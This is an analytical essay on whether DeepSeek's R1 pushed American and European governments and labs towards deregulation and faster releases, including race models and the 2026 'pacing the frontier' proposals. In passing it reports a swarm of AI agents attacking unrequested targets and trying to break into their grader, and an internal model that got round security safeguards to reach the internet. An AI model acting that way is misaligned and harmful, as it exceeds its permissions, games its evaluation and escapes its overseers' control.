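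A single close and careless competitor, wherever it is based, is enough to cancel both promises. DeepSeek or Moonshot could therefore release Anthropic from its strongest remaining commitment, although the text names neither company. The July 2026 version still contained the appendix with these promises.

### Chinese competition or American?

Competition with each other gave American laboratories plenty of reason to hurry. Grok 3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5 came out within ten days in February 2025. However, explaining the hurry by this competition leads to different predictions than explaining it by pressure from DeepSeek.

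If R1 was the main cause of shorter testing, testing times should have fallen after January 2025, especially for the cheap reasoning models that competed with it directly, and recovered a little by the summer, when DeepSeek had dropped further behind. If the main cause was rivalry among American laboratories, testing times should have started falling earlier, and the pressure should have continued whatever DeepSeek did. The public evidence mostly fits American rivalry. OpenAI was already rushing its tests in May 2024 and kept to its December timetable for o3-mini, and Anthropic's clause on competitors was older than DeepSeek's reasoning models.

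The case that R1 led laboratories to release faster and test less rests mainly on what OpenAI's leaders said that week. Altman praised R1 and promised earlier releases in the same post. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, told reporters that R1 showed the industry was "competitive globally, not just within the U.S.", according to The Hill. Neither remark mentioned testing. Weil also said R1 was "on par with where we were a number of months ago", which suggests he didn't think OpenAI had to drop its precautions to keep up.

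R1 probably did add to the pressure on OpenAI by giving it another serious and much cheaper competitor. The published record can't show whether that shortened a safety test by two days or two weeks. OpenAI's release plans from just before and just after 20 January 2025, together with a list of how many days each model since GPT-4 had spent in testing, would do much to settle the question. The weeks after Kimi K3 came out in July 2026 would make a useful comparison, because K3 arrived at a different point in the American companies' release cycles.

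Semafor reports that by early 2026, some months before the laboratories called for joint pacing, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind were both suggesting that no company could slow down alone without regulation. If the competitive pressure comes mostly from other American companies, American law could relieve much of it without an agreement with China. At the time, however, Washington was moving away from regulation.

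## Whether R1 caused the turn to deregulation

Washington had begun moving away from AI regulation long before R1 came out. Trump told a rally in Iowa in December 2023 that he would cancel Biden's executive order on his first day back in office (The Washington Times, 2024), and the Republican Party put the promise in its platform in July 2024. So R1 can't have started the turn to deregulation. It may have sped it up, or it may only have given people who already wanted deregulation a better argument. Telling which requires knowing what governments had already decided by 27 January 2025, when the fall in Nvidia's shares made DeepSeek famous.

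### Policy before the market fall

Marc Andreessen was already making the argument about China in July 2024. Fortune (2024) reports that, when explaining his support for Trump, he worried that America would "deliberately hamstring ourselves through onerous regulations" while China pressed ahead. After R1, David Sacks also used the verb "hamstring" about Biden's order, so DeepSeek gave him a new example of an old argument. Vance, then a senator, had a different complaint that July, telling a Senate hearing that regulating too early would "entrench the tech incumbents".

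Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January. Eric Gastfriend of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit, told Fortune (2025) that federal agencies then froze their work on Biden's AI policies. Three days later, the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Officials were to identify anything agencies had done under Biden's order that conflicted with this policy, and suspend or rewrite it. They had 180 days, until 22 July, to write an AI Action Plan. The text mentions neither China nor DeepSeek. Gastfriend called the order a placeholder until the administration had a full strategy, which seems right. The administration had set its direction four days before the market fell, but most of the details were still open, and R1 could have influenced those.

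California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed SB 1047 four months earlier, and his reasons don't mention China either. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller ones might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. R1 later gave this objection some support, because DeepSeek had trained a very capable model with fairly little compute. But that is a reason to choose a better criterion for which models safety rules cover, and Newsom wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted".

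France had also settled the character of the Paris summit in advance. The first summit in the series, at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, was about the dangers of frontier AI. By July 2024 the French hosts had given those dangers a lower priority, according to *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* (Pouget, 2024). A French government commission led by the summit's organiser had largely dismissed them as hype. It suspected that talk of danger was helping American companies to justify barriers against newcomers. Vance made much the same accusation in the Senate that July, though his concern was for American start-ups rather than French ones.

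The new name, AI Action Summit, was deliberate. In an interview quoted in *From Safety To Action* (Neuillé, 2025), Anne Bouverot, France's special envoy on AI, said that a focus on safety tends to keep people from "being on the front foot". Safety became part of "Trust in AI", one of five themes, alongside public-interest AI, work, innovation and culture, and global governance. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* page says more than 800 participants had been meeting in preparatory groups since summer 2024. France still did some work on safety, and a week before the summit it announced its own counterpart to the British and American safety institutes.

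### The Paris summit

DeepSeek was a main topic of conversation when the delegates met on 10 and 11 February, NBC Connecticut reported. But Vance didn't mention DeepSeek or China in his speech on the second day, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He came closest when he warned against "cheap tech" that "authoritarian regimes" subsidise and export, and added that "if you aren't paying for the product, you are the product". DeepSeek's free app fits that description, and many listeners must have thought of it, but his own examples were security cameras and 5G equipment, which had worried American officials for years.

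In his best-known lines, Vance said he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety, and that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety". On the day Nvidia's shares fell, Ben Thompson had told Americans to stop wringing their hands. Vance or his speechwriters may have picked up the phrase from the debate over R1, but it is also very common.

DeepSeek had little influence on the rest of the speech. Vance said that the United States was the leader in AI and would stay the leader, and he credited its "open regulatory environment". He never said that China had caught up or that safety measures had slowed American companies. People who thought the disadvantages of restraint had grown too large reasoned from a shrinking American lead, a premise Vance left out. He repeated his point from the previous summer that when a dominant company asks for safety regulation, governments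 should ask whom it benefits. The regulations he attacked by name were Europe's Digital Services Act, which covers online content, and its privacy law, the GDPR. He didn't mention safety frameworks or testing before release, and near the end he said that concerns about safety would not all "go out the window".

The French had shifted the focus of their AI summit from safety towards adoption before Vance was elected. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* describes this shift, which was already clear from the summit's name. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, written by a supporter of Vance, therefore gives him too much credit when it says he "reset the global dialogue". His speech was new mainly in its bluntness and in its open threat that America would not accept tighter European rules on its technology companies.

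The AI Action Summit closed with its *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). More than 60 countries and organisations signed it, including China, but the United States and Britain did not. Vance's speech can't have shaped the text, because the Council of the European Union's copy (2025), sent to national delegations, is dated four days before he spoke. The statement called for safe and trustworthy AI in general terms and was not binding, so refusing to sign it did not loosen any rules.

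Britain's stated reason was nearly the opposite of Vance's. Vance objected to too many rules, while a British government spokesperson said the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance, according to HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*. Britain may also have had Washington's reaction in mind, and it had good reason not to say so.

European leaders also called for lighter rules. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said "We have to cut red tape and we will" while defending the EU's AI Act. The headline of Adamson and Madhani (2025), *JD Vance says AI is ‘on par with the invention of the steam engine’*, also contains her promise, which could be mistaken for Vance's but isn't in the transcript of his speech. President Macron said that Europe would simplify its rules. The desire for lighter rules also predated R1 in Europe.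 During the negotiations over the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy had tried to weaken the parts on powerful models, and Neuillé reports that people argued the law could be lethal for Mistral. R1 probably made the French more hopeful, since a company with modest means had just come close to OpenAI with an open-weight model, which was roughly Mistral's plan.

### Europe's liability rules and Britain's institute

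On the day Vance spoke, the European Commission adopted a work programme that listed its proposed AI Liability Directive for withdrawal. The 2022 proposal dealt with lawsuits over harm caused by AI systems. Claimants often can't show how the harm came about because the company holds the evidence. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) explains that the directive would have let courts order the company to hand over technical documents. If claimants proved the other parts of their case, courts would also have presumed that the company's fault caused the harm, unless the company proved otherwise. The directive was only marginally a safety restraint, because it would have made careless releases more expensive but set no conditions on releasing a model.

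The Commission said it withdrew the directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among the member states. Datta and Hartmann (2025), in *Commission withdraws AI liability directive after Vance attack on regulation*, connected the withdrawal with Vance instead, and wrote that the Commission had added the directive to the list in the final version of the programme. The decision seems to have come suddenly. Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* notes that the Commission had sent out an updated proposal as recently as July 2024. According to Kroet (2025), Axel Voss, who was leading the European Parliament's work on the directive, had only begun that work in February. He called the withdrawal a "strategic mistake".

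Still, a speech in Paris is unlikely to have changed a Commission document on the same day. If American pressure mattered, it was more likely pressure that had built up since Trump's election. IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* notes that technology companies had also been asking for simpler rules. According to Verfassungsblog, American opposition may have influenced the decision, but the directive was already in trouble before the summit. Its account doesn't involve DeepSeek. The AI Act stayed in force, and its duties for general-purpose models began on schedule that August. But in November 2025, ten months after R1, the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring.

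Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February. In the UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the name would reflect a focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, but that the institute's work "won't change". The announcement does not mention DeepSeek or China, but it says the institute will not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". Trump had attacked "ideological bias" in AI in his order of 23 January, and Vance had raised the same theme in his speech three days before the renaming, so this sentence looks intended to reassure Washington.

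Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* took the new name and the refusal to sign in Paris as hints that Britain would follow America towards innovation with little regulation. Kyle's account has held up better. The institute got a new team on criminal misuse, and in 2026 it was still testing frontier models, including Kimi K3, for dangerous abilities. The government did want AI to drive growth, but it had published its plan for this on 13 January, a week before R1's release.

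### How Congress used DeepSeek

R1 had its clearest effect on policy towards DeepSeek itself. Within three weeks of the market fall, Italy's data protection authority had ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, and Texas, New York and Australia had banned its app from government devices. None of these measures eased regulation of American developers.

The same is true of the largest American investigation, *DeepSeek Unmasked*, which the House Select Committee on China published on 16 April 2025. The committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, called the app "a weapon in the Chinese Communist Party's arsenal" in its announcement, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025). The committee concluded that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China, censors its answers, very probably distilled American models, and used restricted Nvidia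 chips. According to Mintz's *House Select Committee Publishes Report on DeepSeek* (2025), the committee found that the chatbot alters or suppresses answers on politically sensitive topics in 85% of cases. The announcement overstates this finding, saying that more than 85% of DeepSeek's responses are manipulated, without limiting the figure to politically sensitive topics.

The committee asked for wider export controls, better enforcement, and preparation for a surprise Chinese advance in AI. It also wanted agencies to promote innovation and adoption, but it did not ask anyone to cut safety rules. The bills that Mintz lists from that spring would restrict investment in Chinese AI or ban trade in AI technology with China. In April the Commerce Department began requiring a licence for more of Nvidia's sales to China, the first such step under Trump. By July, however, the administration had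 agreed to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip there again.

On 8 April, a House science subcommittee held a hearing called "DeepSeek: A Deep Dive", at which Adam Thierer testified. R Street Institute's *Testimony in Review* (2025) records that the chairman, Jay Obernolte, opened his questions by asking about the spread of state AI laws. Republicans at the hearing said that blocking those laws could help the United States compete with DeepSeek, according to MLex's *Blocking state AI proposals debated at US House hearing on DeepSeek*. No state law had affected how DeepSeek built R1 or when OpenAI released o3. The members were talking about future burdens, and OpenAI had asked for the same protection in March.

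The idea soon became a bill. At a Senate hearing on 8 May, Ted Cruz suggested a pause on state AI laws. In his opening remarks, transcribed by the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), he called for beating China, then presented a choice between American "entrepreneurial freedom" and the "command and control policies of Europe". As evidence about China, he cited the goal it announced in 2017 of leading the world in AI by 2030. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the Republican Gus Bilirakis said at a House hearing two weeks later that heavy-handed regulation would give China the lead. Both men could have made these arguments without R1.

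However, News From The States reported in May that federal AI rules had had support from both parties in the previous Congress, but that many Republicans who used to favour them now wanted to block state laws first. They said a pause would give Congress time to write one national standard. This shift is the best sign that R1 may have moved votes, because a bipartisan House task force had published its findings as recently as December 2024, and R1 came out between the two. But in the same period a new Republican president hostile to Biden's AI policy took office, and several hundred new state bills appeared. The article doesn't separate these influences, and a party's members often adopt their president's view without any outside event to persuade them.

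Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into their budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in the early hours of 1 July (Hendrix, 2025, *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*). The margin exaggerates the opposition. Cruz and the Republican Marsha Blackburn had been working on a shorter ban, and once their compromise collapsed, senators who liked the idea had little reason to keep defending it. But the result does show that the argument about China did little to overcome other interests. PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* quotes an argument that the states were the ones protecting children online and artists' names and likenesses. In Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025), Doug Kelly, who ran a group backed by Meta, said that China would be the one to benefit from the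 vote.

Three weeks later the White House published the AI Action Plan that Trump had ordered in January. It directed agencies to remove rules that hindered AI and to consider a state's AI laws when awarding federal funding. It also called for research on making AI systems easier to understand and control, and for government tests of frontier models for national security risks. By then almost no federal safety rules remained to be loosened. R1's influence is easiest to see in two other parts of the plan, which encouraged American companies to publish open-weight models and directed CAISI, the renamed American safety institute, to examine Chinese models for censorship and propaganda.

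The main measures up to that point compare as follows:

| Measure | Aimed at DeepSeek or China? | Loosened safety restraint? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal of Biden's order, January 2025 | No | Yes, it ended the reporting duty |
| Bans on DeepSeek's app, from January 2025 | Yes | No |
| EU's withdrawal of its liability proposal, February 2025 | No | Slightly, by dropping a planned rule |
| Renaming of the British institute, February 2025 | No | No |
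| New licence rule for Nvidia's chips, April 2025 | Yes | No |
| Ban on enforcing state AI laws, May to July 2025 | No, though supporters cited China | It would have, but the Senate removed it |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | In part | In part |

Only the Action Plan both targeted China and loosened safety rules; the other measures did one or the other. If R1 had been driving deregulation, more of them would probably have done both.

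### Safety rules after R1

American safety law has grown stricter since R1, mostly in the states. In September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, California governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53. It requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects employees who raise concerns. SB 53 is milder than SB 1047, so signing it doesn't show that Newsom had become stricter. But R1's release between the veto and the signing did not stop him from adopting the country's first law of this kind.

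Trump tried again to limit state AI regulation with an executive order on 11 December 2025, but New York still passed its RAISE Act. Alex Bores, a state legislator, said that supporters had defeated an attempt to stop the law "through executive action", according to News Photos Features. The Paypers reported in November 2026 that the law will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours from January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois went further in July 2026 with a law that the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

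The federal government changed course more abruptly. In June 2026 Trump signed an order for a voluntary framework under which companies would show the government their best models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, a tool for holding back foreign rivals, to make an American developer, Anthropic, withdraw its two most advanced models. They did not return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An analysis in Lawfare that October called the result a licensing system in practice, although the order says it creates no licensing requirement.

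Biden's order had only required companies to file reports. Seventeen months after Trump revoked it, his administration took finished Anthropic models off the market for 19 days. The American lead was not clearly longer than in January 2025, when R1 was about four months behind. Estimates from May 2026 put the best Chinese and open-weight models four to eight months behind. This suggests that a close Chinese competitor is not enough to make a government abandon restraint.

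Supporters of deregulation could answer that officials cared less about the race by 2026 because AI's dangers, especially in hacking, had become much easier to see. That is probably true, but it also means that R1's influence on policy was weak enough for other events to outweigh it within a year and a half.

### Cause, accelerant or justification

R1 caused the measures against DeepSeek. Without it there would have been no app to ban and no *DeepSeek Unmasked* report. It did not cause the deregulation of January 2025, which Trump had promised for a year, or the change of subject at the Paris summit, which the French had planned since the previous summer.

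R1 was mostly a justification for the attempt to block state laws. Free-market groups and technology companies wanted federal protection from those laws for their own reasons, and the spring hearings let them present it as an answer to DeepSeek. R1 may also have sped up the turn in Congress by making Republicans who had once supported federal rules more willing to put them off, but this didn't produce a law. The strongest case for a lasting effect is the Action Plan's support for open-weight models. Keeping weights private is a kind of restraint, though companies did it partly for commercial reasons.

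Dated drafts would settle much of this. If a draft of Vance's speech from before 27 January already had the lines about hand-wringing and cheap technology, R1 did not prompt them. An early outline of the Action Plan would show whether it included open-weight models before DeepSeek became famous. In Brussels, it would help to find the last draft of the work programme that did not list the liability directive for withdrawal. If that draft dates from early February, R1 or American pressure could have influenced the decision, whereas a December date would make Trump's election a much more plausible influence.

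One could find when each Republican in Congress who supported federal AI rules in 2024 first spoke against such rules or in favour of blocking state AI laws. If they changed their minds in November and December, that would point to the election as the cause. A cluster of changes in the last days of January and in February, especially among members who mentioned DeepSeek and had previously shown little interest in state laws, would be good evidence that R1 changed their minds.

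## How far a smaller lead limits restraint

A developer with a four-month lead loses it by waiting four months. Both sides of the argument over R1 accepted some version of this. Sacks and Thierer concluded that America could no longer risk much restraint, while Amodei concluded that it should keep chips from China to lengthen the lead and leave more time for caution. In 2026 his company, Anthropic, was still arguing that democracies already had the advantage in compute and mainly had to avoid wasting it.

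### Lead, delay and what remains

In its simplest form the limit is a subtraction:

remaining lead = lead at the start − delay

Estimates made in 2026 put China's lag at about two to eight months. By this rule, American developers could have stopped for that long before the best Chinese model caught up, or spread the same delay over a longer period by slowing down. The table shows how long a four-month lead, about what America had when R1 came out, would last.

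| Leader's pace | Rival's progress is independent | Half of the rival's progress depends on the leader's |
|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 4 months | 8 months |
| Half the usual pace | 8 months | 16 months |
| Three quarters of the usual pace | 16 months | 32 months |

The middle column applies only if the rival carries on as before. If the rival slows by the same amount, because of a treaty, a shortage of chips or its own worries about safety, the lead doesn't shrink.

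A delay shortens a leader's lead by less when the rival is learning from the leader's releases. This would have applied to the tests of o1 if DeepSeek was learning from OpenAI's releases. If half of a rival's progress depends on the leader's, a leader six months ahead could delay for a year before the rival caught up. Nobody knows the real share. *America First*, an essay, proposes measuring how much of each foreign release derives from what American models had already shown in public. If much of it does, the essay argues, American laboratories could slow down together, without China, and keep most of their lead. It also points out that they could slow public releases more than their own research. That would give followers less to learn from, but it would not prevent accidents inside a laboratory.

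A smaller lead hardly limits most of what safety advocates ask for. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a November 2025 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates that their concrete demands would change the race by perhaps 1 or 2%, and compares this with a tenfold American advantage in compute. A smaller lead seriously limits only proposals to slow development itself.

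### If losing is not the worst outcome

The subtraction also assumes that restraint has to end when the lead does. A developer that would rather come second than cause a catastrophe could go on being careful. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a model of a race in which this preference matters. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has some level of capability, and each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI will not cause a disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down:

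score = capability − safety

The team with the highest score wins. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and the losers each get 1 − e, where e is enmity. If there is a disaster, everyone gets 0. Losing is therefore as bad as a disaster when e = 1, while at e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins.

When every team knows the others' capabilities, only the top two matter, and the leader chooses

safety = lead ÷ enmity

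up to the maximum of 1. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.25. If enmity is 1, it can afford a safety level of only 0.25, which leaves a 75% chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.5, it can afford 0.5. To overtake, the second team would then have to cut its own safety to just under 0.25, giving it slightly less than a one-in-four chance of a good result. By accepting defeat it gets 0.5 × 0.5, which is also 0.25, so it gains nothing by trying. At an enmity of 0.25 the leader can be perfectly safe.

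The rule that a leader can be careful only to the extent of its lead holds only when losing is as bad as a disaster. In other cases, how careful the leader can be depends on how much the follower would risk to avoid losing. If Ó hÉigeartaigh was right that Beijing was not trying to win a race to AGI, American developers had more room for caution than the gap in months suggests. Persuading the Chinese government that second place would be intolerable would reduce that room, even if the gap stayed the same.

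This argument works only if the follower believes in the danger. A follower that thinks a disaster impossible will drop all its precautions to get ahead, and the leader can then rely only on its lead. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

### What a release like R1 reveals

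R1 also changed what American developers knew about their competition. Armstrong and colleagues compared teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. They found that knowing more increases the danger. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2, the risk of disaster in their model is zero if the teams know nothing, 33% if each knows only its own capability, and 42% if each knows both. Teams that know they are close can decide the race with a small cut in safety, whereas the same cut only slightly improves a team's chance of winning if the teams know nothing.

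The last step doesn't hold for all values. If enmity is 0.5 and capabilities fall between 0 and 1, the risk is 42% with full knowledge and 56% with private knowledge.

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model a race in which a higher score makes victory more likely but not certain. They call a race more decisive the more a small advantage raises the chance of winning, and more decisive races are usually more dangerous. Learning about a rival can raise or lower the danger. Teams that discover they are close compete harder, while teams that discover they are far apart compete less fiercely because a little extra speed is unlikely to change the result. The safety gained when teams learn they are far apart can outweigh the safety lost when they learn they are close.

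By either account, R1 was bad news for restraint. It showed many Americans that their lead was months long when they had thought it was years. R1 also added a competitor. Amodei told ChinaTalk in February 2025 that three to five American companies could make models at or near the frontier, and that one Chinese company had now joined them. In the 2013 model, adding a fifth team reduces the average gap between the top two from a fifth of the range of capabilities to a sixth, so the extra competitor matters less than the discovery that the race is close.

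The 2023 model also implies that measuring the lag well can help. When CAISI reported in May 2026 that DeepSeek's best model was eight months behind, it gave American companies a reason to hurry less. Exaggerating how close China is does the opposite. Tests for dangerous abilities are more awkward, because the results also show how capable a model is. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) warns, citing Emery-Xu and colleagues, that competitors may sacrifice safety to catch up if such results show they are falling behind.

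Some evidence suggests that people behave like this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development over repeated rounds. They responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. However, volunteers in a game have much less to lose than a company does. The finding also doesn't fit R1 very well, because the American companies were still ahead after its release. DeepSeek and Moonshot were the companies behind, and Moonshot later weakened its own model's hacking skills while it was still behind.

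### The pacing proposal of September 2026

The limit became a practical matter on 12 September 2026, when Amodei (2026) called for slower development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Pacing meant giving companies enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it, without halting training. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement). His second was the July attack on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the system that was grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

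He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law would otherwise forbid it.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

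Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that period were too weak to show the problems that mattered. By 2026 models were capable enough to show them, and he believed that "even an extra year or two" of work on these models could greatly reduce the danger.

Three competitors agreed with Dario Amodei the same day. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier joint calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. That evening, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that the direction was correct and that the details needed working out.

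Amodei also wrote in the essay that the size of the American lead over authoritarian countries would limit how far democracies could slow down by themselves. He argued that slowing by more than that lead would let Chinese projects pull ahead and create a serious risk to national security.

A lead of two to eight months is too short for the delay of a year or two that Amodei wanted, unless Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress or the lead gets longer. By his own reasoning, the second step could provide only part of that time, and the rest would have to come from tighter export controls or an agreement with China. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) sets out the kinds of agreement he had in mind, from easiest to hardest. The two countries could ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. They could test models before release,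 possibly through a global standards body. Or they could set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which he compared to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

Public warnings may shorten a lead. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) models two laboratories, A and B. A tests its model for a dangerous ability, and is more likely to find evidence of one if its research has passed some milestone. When B sees a warning, it therefore raises its estimate of A's progress and decides whether to speed up. Suppose A finds danger 30% of the time, and has passed the milestone in 80% of those cases and 40% of the others. B puts the chance that A has passed the milestone at 52% before any warning and 80% after one. In his essay, Amodei told every laboratory in China that AI was now speeding up AI research. But Anthropic and OpenAI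 had both already described this publicly, so he probably revealed little.

### Replies from Washington and China

Sacks, who had left the administration by then, answered the same day by repeating his argument after R1 that slowing down lets adversaries catch up. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, the proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to get rules written in their favour. The challenge was fair, since both companies could slow their own work whenever they chose. But a company that slows down alone loses ground to its American competitors as well as to China, which is why Amodei's second step needed all of them. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations made a similar point about the industry's competing incentives in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*.

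Trump was more dismissive. On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail America needed was a strong and smart president, and added "Whoever wins AI, wins!", according to *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026). In a phone call that Nvidia's Jensen Huang put on speaker for an audience, Trump said that whatever Amodei had written "won't stop our progress".

China's foreign ministry called the American discussion "fear-mongering" that would hamper sound global governance of AI. Babic, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, told Forlini that the essay was self-serving and came just as the gap was closing, "as an attempt to hang on to a vanishing market lead". Amodei asked for both a speed limit and continued controls on chips. If both sides slow down equally, the leader stays ahead, and chip controls would make it even harder to catch up. China therefore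 had good reason to be suspicious, even if the danger was real. Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA thought Xi wanted a serious dialogue on the safety of frontier models, but said the two countries hadn't yet agreed on basic questions, such as which models to test and how.

The talks that followed produced more than these replies suggested, but they did not lead to a slowdown. After Trump and Xi met in late September, the White House announced a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

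The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a broader agreement on safety management. That description may be too generous, since EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) found no specific safety mechanism in the Chinese foreign ministry's account. It also reports that Trump spoke against global rules at the same gathering, while Xi called for coordination.

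Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had tightened its limits on advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent saw no conflict between the military agreement and the race. He said America's technological lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The two presidents were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

The military promise is closest to the first of Amodei's three kinds of agreement, a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses. Neither meeting's published results require anyone to test a model before release or to develop one more slowly.

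### What the companies had done by December

OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got round security safeguards and accessed the internet without permission. Anthropic went further on 30 November, without an incident to prompt it. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that the company put off pre-training, the long first stage of training, for its next model until at least January. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones.

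Amodei (2026) announced these measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wrote that evaluators had begun work inside Anthropic and that a White House accord had recommended similar steps to the whole industry. He asked Congress for mandatory testing and a longer waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimated how much these measures would delay AI that fully automates AI research and AI that can do nearly all office work. The table gives the median estimates from *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026).

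| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait after every new model | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait after every new model | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

He estimated that delaying pre-training by six weeks would cause an overall delay of only two or three days, though he thought the true figure was slightly higher. The overall delay is small because research continues in the meantime.

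These estimates are very uncertain, but they allow a rough comparison with the lead. Anthropic's two-week delay would use up about a sixth of a three-month lead, and less of a longer one. If only American companies observed the 60- to 90-day wait, the two-month delay would use up about two thirds of a three-month lead or a quarter of an eight-month one, and the delay to the second milestone would be longer than the entire three-month lead.

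The companies' actions by December were therefore well within Amodei's limit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed with him that America was far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and had other ways of slowing China. Lifland thought the precautions far too small. He thought making superintelligent AI safe would take many years, much longer than the American lead, so he wanted America to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. If the negotiations failed, he would resume "as slowly as possible without losing to China", which is the same limit as Amodei's. In November, Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". By 7 December he would support one if it was verifiable and included China, according to Betz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*.

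Releases did not slow down that autumn. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks by Artificial Analysis's count, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 the same month. Google alone was releasing a model every 12 days, compared with about one product every 19 days at OpenAI in early 2025, when OpenAI's testers were complaining of haste. The companies had mostly trained these models before or soon after the September statements, so a delay in training would not affect releases until 2027.

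### How long the mood of January 2025 lasted

In January 2025 Altman responded to the news of a close Chinese rival by promising earlier releases. In September 2026 he endorsed slower development, although China's lag was about as short as before, at 4.4 months by Mozilla's measure. In less than two years, the people who ran the leading American laboratories had abandoned the belief that a small lead rules out restraint. They did so because AI had started to speed up its own development and had broken into real companies' systems, not because China had fallen behind.

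The argument that a smaller lead leaves less room for restraint lasted better outside the laboratories than inside them. Sacks and Trump said much the same in September 2026 as they had after R1. Even Amodei kept the core of the argument, since he treated the size of the American lead as the limit on how much democracies could give up by themselves.

The reversal is easy to overstate. Altman's promise in 2025 brought forward at most a product or two, and by December 2026 his support for pacing had not visibly delayed any. Anthropic's delay to its next model was a firmer commitment, but the company had given no starting date more specific than "at least January".
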